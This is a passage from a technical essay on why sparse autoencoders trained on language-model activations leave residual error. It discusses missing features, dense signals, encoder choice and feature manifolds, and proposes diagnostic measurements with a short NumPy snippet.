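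The method worked much better in a more realistic control. Engels and colleagues treated an SAE's own reconstructions as the activations, so that they knew the true features, and deleted latents as before. They added random noise either to the activations, to imitate dense structure, or to the SAE's output, to imitate its mistakes. Their estimate of dense structure had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the SAE's mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to its output. The linear and nonlinear parts therefore seem informative if real features resemble the directions an SAE learns. If real features overlap more than those directions do, the nonlinear part will include some features the SAE has not learned.

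### Features not yet learned

The simplest cause of SAE error is a dictionary that lacks some of the model's features. Engels and colleagues write the error as the sum of three terms: features without a latent, dense structure that no sparse code can represent, and errors the SAE introduces while reconstructing the features it has. Only the first term should shrink much as the SAE gets wider, and the linear error does shrink.

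Errors also persist on the same tokens as SAEs get larger. A larger SAE's squared error is close to the same fraction of a smaller SAE's on every token, although the approximation gets worse as the difference in width grows. If most of the error came from missing features, a larger SAE should fix some tokens completely and leave others unchanged. The even improvement fits better with a large part of the error coming from something that extra latents do not address.

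Training an SAE on a narrower range of text can give each feature a better chance of getting its own latent. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (*Resurrecting the Salmon*, 2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At the same width and L0, their SAEs explain about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's and recover more of the language model's loss. Some of their latents are specific to medicine, such as one for infectious mononucleosis, while comparable Gemma Scope latents respond to words like "often" or "overall".

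The medical SAEs leave a smaller residual than Gemma Scope does, and it is less linearly predictable and more nonlinear. O'Neill and colleagues take this to mean that the medical SAEs have learned most of the linear features of the domain. That may be right, but a smaller FVU also lowers the minimum for $R^2$, so a residual can become less predictable just by shrinking.

The gain in variance is also hard to interpret, because PCA would explain more variance too if it were fitted to medical text. The widest SAEs have over a million latents, and training used 49 million tokens from a collection of about 50 million, which left little new text for testing. A fair test would fit both PCA and an SAE to each kind of text and score all four on held-out medical documents. If the matching rank is higher for the medical pair, the narrower domain helps the SAE more than it helps PCA.

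### Dense components

Some information is relevant at every token, such as the token's position in the text. After Delisle and Tan removed PC1, a linear regression on the rest of the activation explained 68–95% of the variance in the logarithm of token position in eight models. An SAE needs at least one active latent to represent such a signal at nearly every token, whereas PCA captures it with one component if the signal varies enough to be among the leading ones.

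These signals come from the model, not from SAE training. Sun and colleagues identified the dense latents, those active on more than 10% of tokens, in an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace these latents span from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared much as before. The results were the same for SAEs with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents.

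Some dense latents in these SAEs track a token's position in the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Others lie mostly in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. One pair of these affects how confident the prediction is, because the final normalisation step divides by the activation's total size.

This evidence covers only dense signals that the SAE has already found, so it does not show how much of the remaining error is dense. It does make Gao and colleagues' suggestion more plausible. A model with a few dozen strong dense signals may well have many weak ones, and an SAE with 64 active latents would not have enough to give each signal its own.

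### Errors in choosing latents

Even with a good dictionary, the encoder may pick the wrong latents or give them the wrong coefficients. Engels and colleagues tested this on several SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that adds latents one by one and readjusts their coefficients. They used the same number of latents on each token as the encoder had. Total FVU fell by only 3–5%, and the nonlinear part hardly changed.

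Systematically small coefficients are not the main problem either. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but an error at right angles to the reconstruction would also make them shorter. A reconstruction with 90% of the activation's length has 81% of its squared length, and such an error would account for the other 19%. If shrinkage were the only cause, the linear error would point in the same direction as the activation, but its cosine with the activation is only about 0.5.

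So the encoder seems to cause a small share of the error, given the dictionary. But gradient pursuit is a greedy search and can miss the best combination. This experiment also could not show whether a dictionary trained together with a better encoder would turn out differently.

### Features with several dimensions

For features that need more than one direction, such as the ring of months in Mistral-7B, a rough volume argument explains the exponent in Dalili and Mahdavi's lower bound on the number of directions.

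Suppose a feature of fixed strength takes values in every direction of a $D$-dimensional space, and that $k$ latents are available for it on each token (here $k$ counts only the latents used for this one feature). From $N$ directions one can form at most about $N^k$ combinations. Each combination spans a $k$-dimensional subspace, which comes within a distance $\varepsilon$ of only a thin slice of the possible values. The slice has thickness of about $\varepsilon$ in the remaining $D - k$ dimensions, so its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{D-k}$. To cover everything, $N^k \varepsilon^{D-k}$ must be at least some constant, which gives

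$$N \ge C \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(D-k)/k}.$$

For a four-dimensional feature and one active latent, the exponent is 3, so halving the error takes about $2^3 = 8$ times as many directions. With two active latents, the exponent is 1, so it takes about twice as many. With four, the feature can be represented exactly, because four directions span the whole space, although an SAE needs at least five directions because its coefficients can't be negative. PCA would use four components for this feature on every token, whether or not the feature is present.

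The bound applies to distance, while FVU is based on squared distance. With one active latent, doubling the number of directions for a four-dimensional feature could therefore lower its squared error by up to 37%. Doubling the width improved Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAE by only 12%. Features with only a few dimensions would explain this slow progress only if they received few of the new latents.

At the other extreme, noise behaves like a feature with thousands of dimensions. For $D = 4{,}000$ and all 64 latents, the same scaling allows the squared error to fall by only about 2% each time the width doubles, which would look almost constant over the range of widths that researchers can test. Dense, noise-like structure is therefore a better candidate for the constant term than rings or curves.

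Dalili and Mahdavi also trained TopK SAEs on synthetic activations in which they knew each feature's subspace. When they lowered L0 from 64 to 32, the number of latents that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to about 647. For four-dimensional features, it stayed near 8. Higher-dimensional features therefore seem to split up first when active latents become scarce, and reconstruction gets worse at the same time. The bound does not prove that training must produce a fragmented dictionary. It also applies only when too few latents are available for a feature, and an SAE with an L0 of 64 can often activate two or three for the same feature.

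Work on real models has mostly studied how SAEs represent such features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) examines concepts that vary continuously, such as age, temperature and colour. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for each concept lie along a smooth curve or surface, called a manifold. Moving an activation along the manifold changes the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use it.

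An SAE can represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that span its subspace, or by tiling it with many latents that each cover a small region. Bhalla and colleagues find that trained SAEs mix the two, with redundant, overlapping latents. In synthetic data, compact groups emerged only in a narrow range of L0, and low reconstruction error did not guarantee them. Manifolds may therefore make an SAE harder to interpret without raising its FVU much.

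Tiling could still increase the residual indirectly, by using up latents that rarer features need. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model an SAE as a fixed stock of latents that training distributes among features. The $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the error on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, adding latents to common manifolds keeps yielding small improvements, so these manifolds take most of the latents. In one simulation with a single manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

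Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real manifolds. ReLU SAEs tiled a circle of fixed radius with dozens of latents. When the radius also varied, as a real feature's strength might, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents early on. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case describes language models.

### Diagnosing a residual

These causes have different effects, so four measurements on an existing SAE can narrow them down. The measurements need the activations and the SAE's errors, both with PC1 removed, on separate tokens for fitting and testing.

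The eigenvalues of the error's covariance matrix show how the error is distributed across directions. For PCA, these are the eigenvalues of the dropped components. For an SAE, a flat spectrum would mean that the error is spread over many directions, while a few large eigenvalues would mean that it is concentrated in a few, and adding a small number of dense components could correct it.

We can test linear predictability by fitting the matrix $B$ and comparing $R^2$ with the FVU. Restricting the predictor to $q$ output directions then shows what $q$ additional coefficients per token could recover without retraining the SAE.

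```
mx, me = X_fit.mean(0), E_fit.mean(0)       # E = X - sae(X), without PC1
xf, xt = X_fit - mx, X_test - mx
ef, et = E_fit - me, E_test - me
B = np.linalg.lstsq(xf, ef, rcond=None)[0]
r2 = 1 - ((et - xt @ B)**2).sum() / (et**2).sum()
V = np.linalg.svd(xf @ B, full_matrices=False)[2][:q]
patch = xt @ B @ V.T @ V                    # only q directions
r2_q = 1 - ((et - patch)**2).sum() / (et**2).sum()
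```

If `r2` is 0.5 but `r2_q` is 0.05 at $q = 64$, linear error exists, but no small set of components will remove it. I have not found published values of `r2_q` for any SAE.

Sorting the tokens by squared error shows what share of it comes from the worst 1%, both overall and among extreme-norm tokens. In Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs for GPT-2, extreme-norm tokens are 1.4% of the sample and account for 0.6% of the error outside PC1. In those for Qwen-2.5-7B, they are 1.9% of the sample and account for 26% of the error. Training with PC1 removed lowers the Qwen figure to about 5%, so the high share came from how the SAE reconstructed PC1. For ordinary tokens, comparing with a wider SAE can show whether the largest errors fall on the same tokens.

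At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues added one part of the SAE error back to the reconstruction, spliced the result into the language model, and measured how far the loss fell. Restoring either the linear or the nonlinear error recovered loss roughly in proportion to the size of that part, with perhaps slightly more for the linear error. Both parts therefore do some harm, and neither seems to be the sole source of the unusual damage that Gurnee reported for SAE errors. The same test on PCA would restore the dropped components in bands, for example the 65th to the 256th and then the rest.

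A fifth measurement uses other SAEs to predict the error. It requires SAEs for the previous layer's activation and for the attention and feed-forward outputs that are added to it. Engels and colleagues used the SAE reconstructions of these three to predict the error at layer 20. Each reconstruction explained 6–10% of the total error and 4–14% of the nonlinear part. A small share of the error that looks unstructured at one layer can therefore be predicted from SAEs elsewhere in the model.

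### Combining a dense part with an SAE

If activations contain both dense signals and sparse features, the natural model keeps the exact coefficients of the first $q$ components, as was done for PC1 alone, and uses an SAE for the rest. Engels and colleagues suggested adding a low-rank dense channel to SAEs but did not test one. They also pointed to older methods that separate sparse from dense structure outside language models.

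The closest published test is the $q = 1$ case, Delisle and Tan's SAE with PC1 handled separately. Among the nine language models, it made a large difference to FVU only in Qwen-2.5-7B. In DINOv2, an image model whose PC1 holds 96% of the variance, the same method lowered FVU outside PC1 from 0.343 to 0.333. Handling a random direction separately gave 0.344, so the small gain came from PC1 itself. No one seems to have published language model results that combine several principal components with an SAE under one budget of coefficients.

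Existing figures give a rough idea of when a larger $q$ would help. In GPT-2 with PC1 handled separately, going from 64 active latents to 63 raises FVU outside PC1 by 0.00076. Replacing a latent with a fixed component therefore helps if the SAE's error along that component is more than 0.00076 of the variance outside PC1 (ignoring any latents that the change frees for other uses).

If the error is spread evenly over GPT-2's 767 remaining directions, each holds only 0.00018, and no component is worth a latent. If the error along each component is instead proportional to the component's variance, the power law estimated for GPT-2 implies that roughly the first 20 components are each worth a latent. The actual distribution is probably between these two, since reconstructing the high-variance directions well reduces the training loss most. Anyone with an SAE can easily measure the error along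 each component before training a combined model.

The full experiment would keep the total at 64 coefficients, handle PC1 separately in every version, and compare $q = 0, 4, 8, 16$ and $32$, using $64 - q$ active latents each time. It should include random directions as a control and report splice cost as well as FVU, because a weak dense signal such as position may affect the model's predictions more than its variance suggests.
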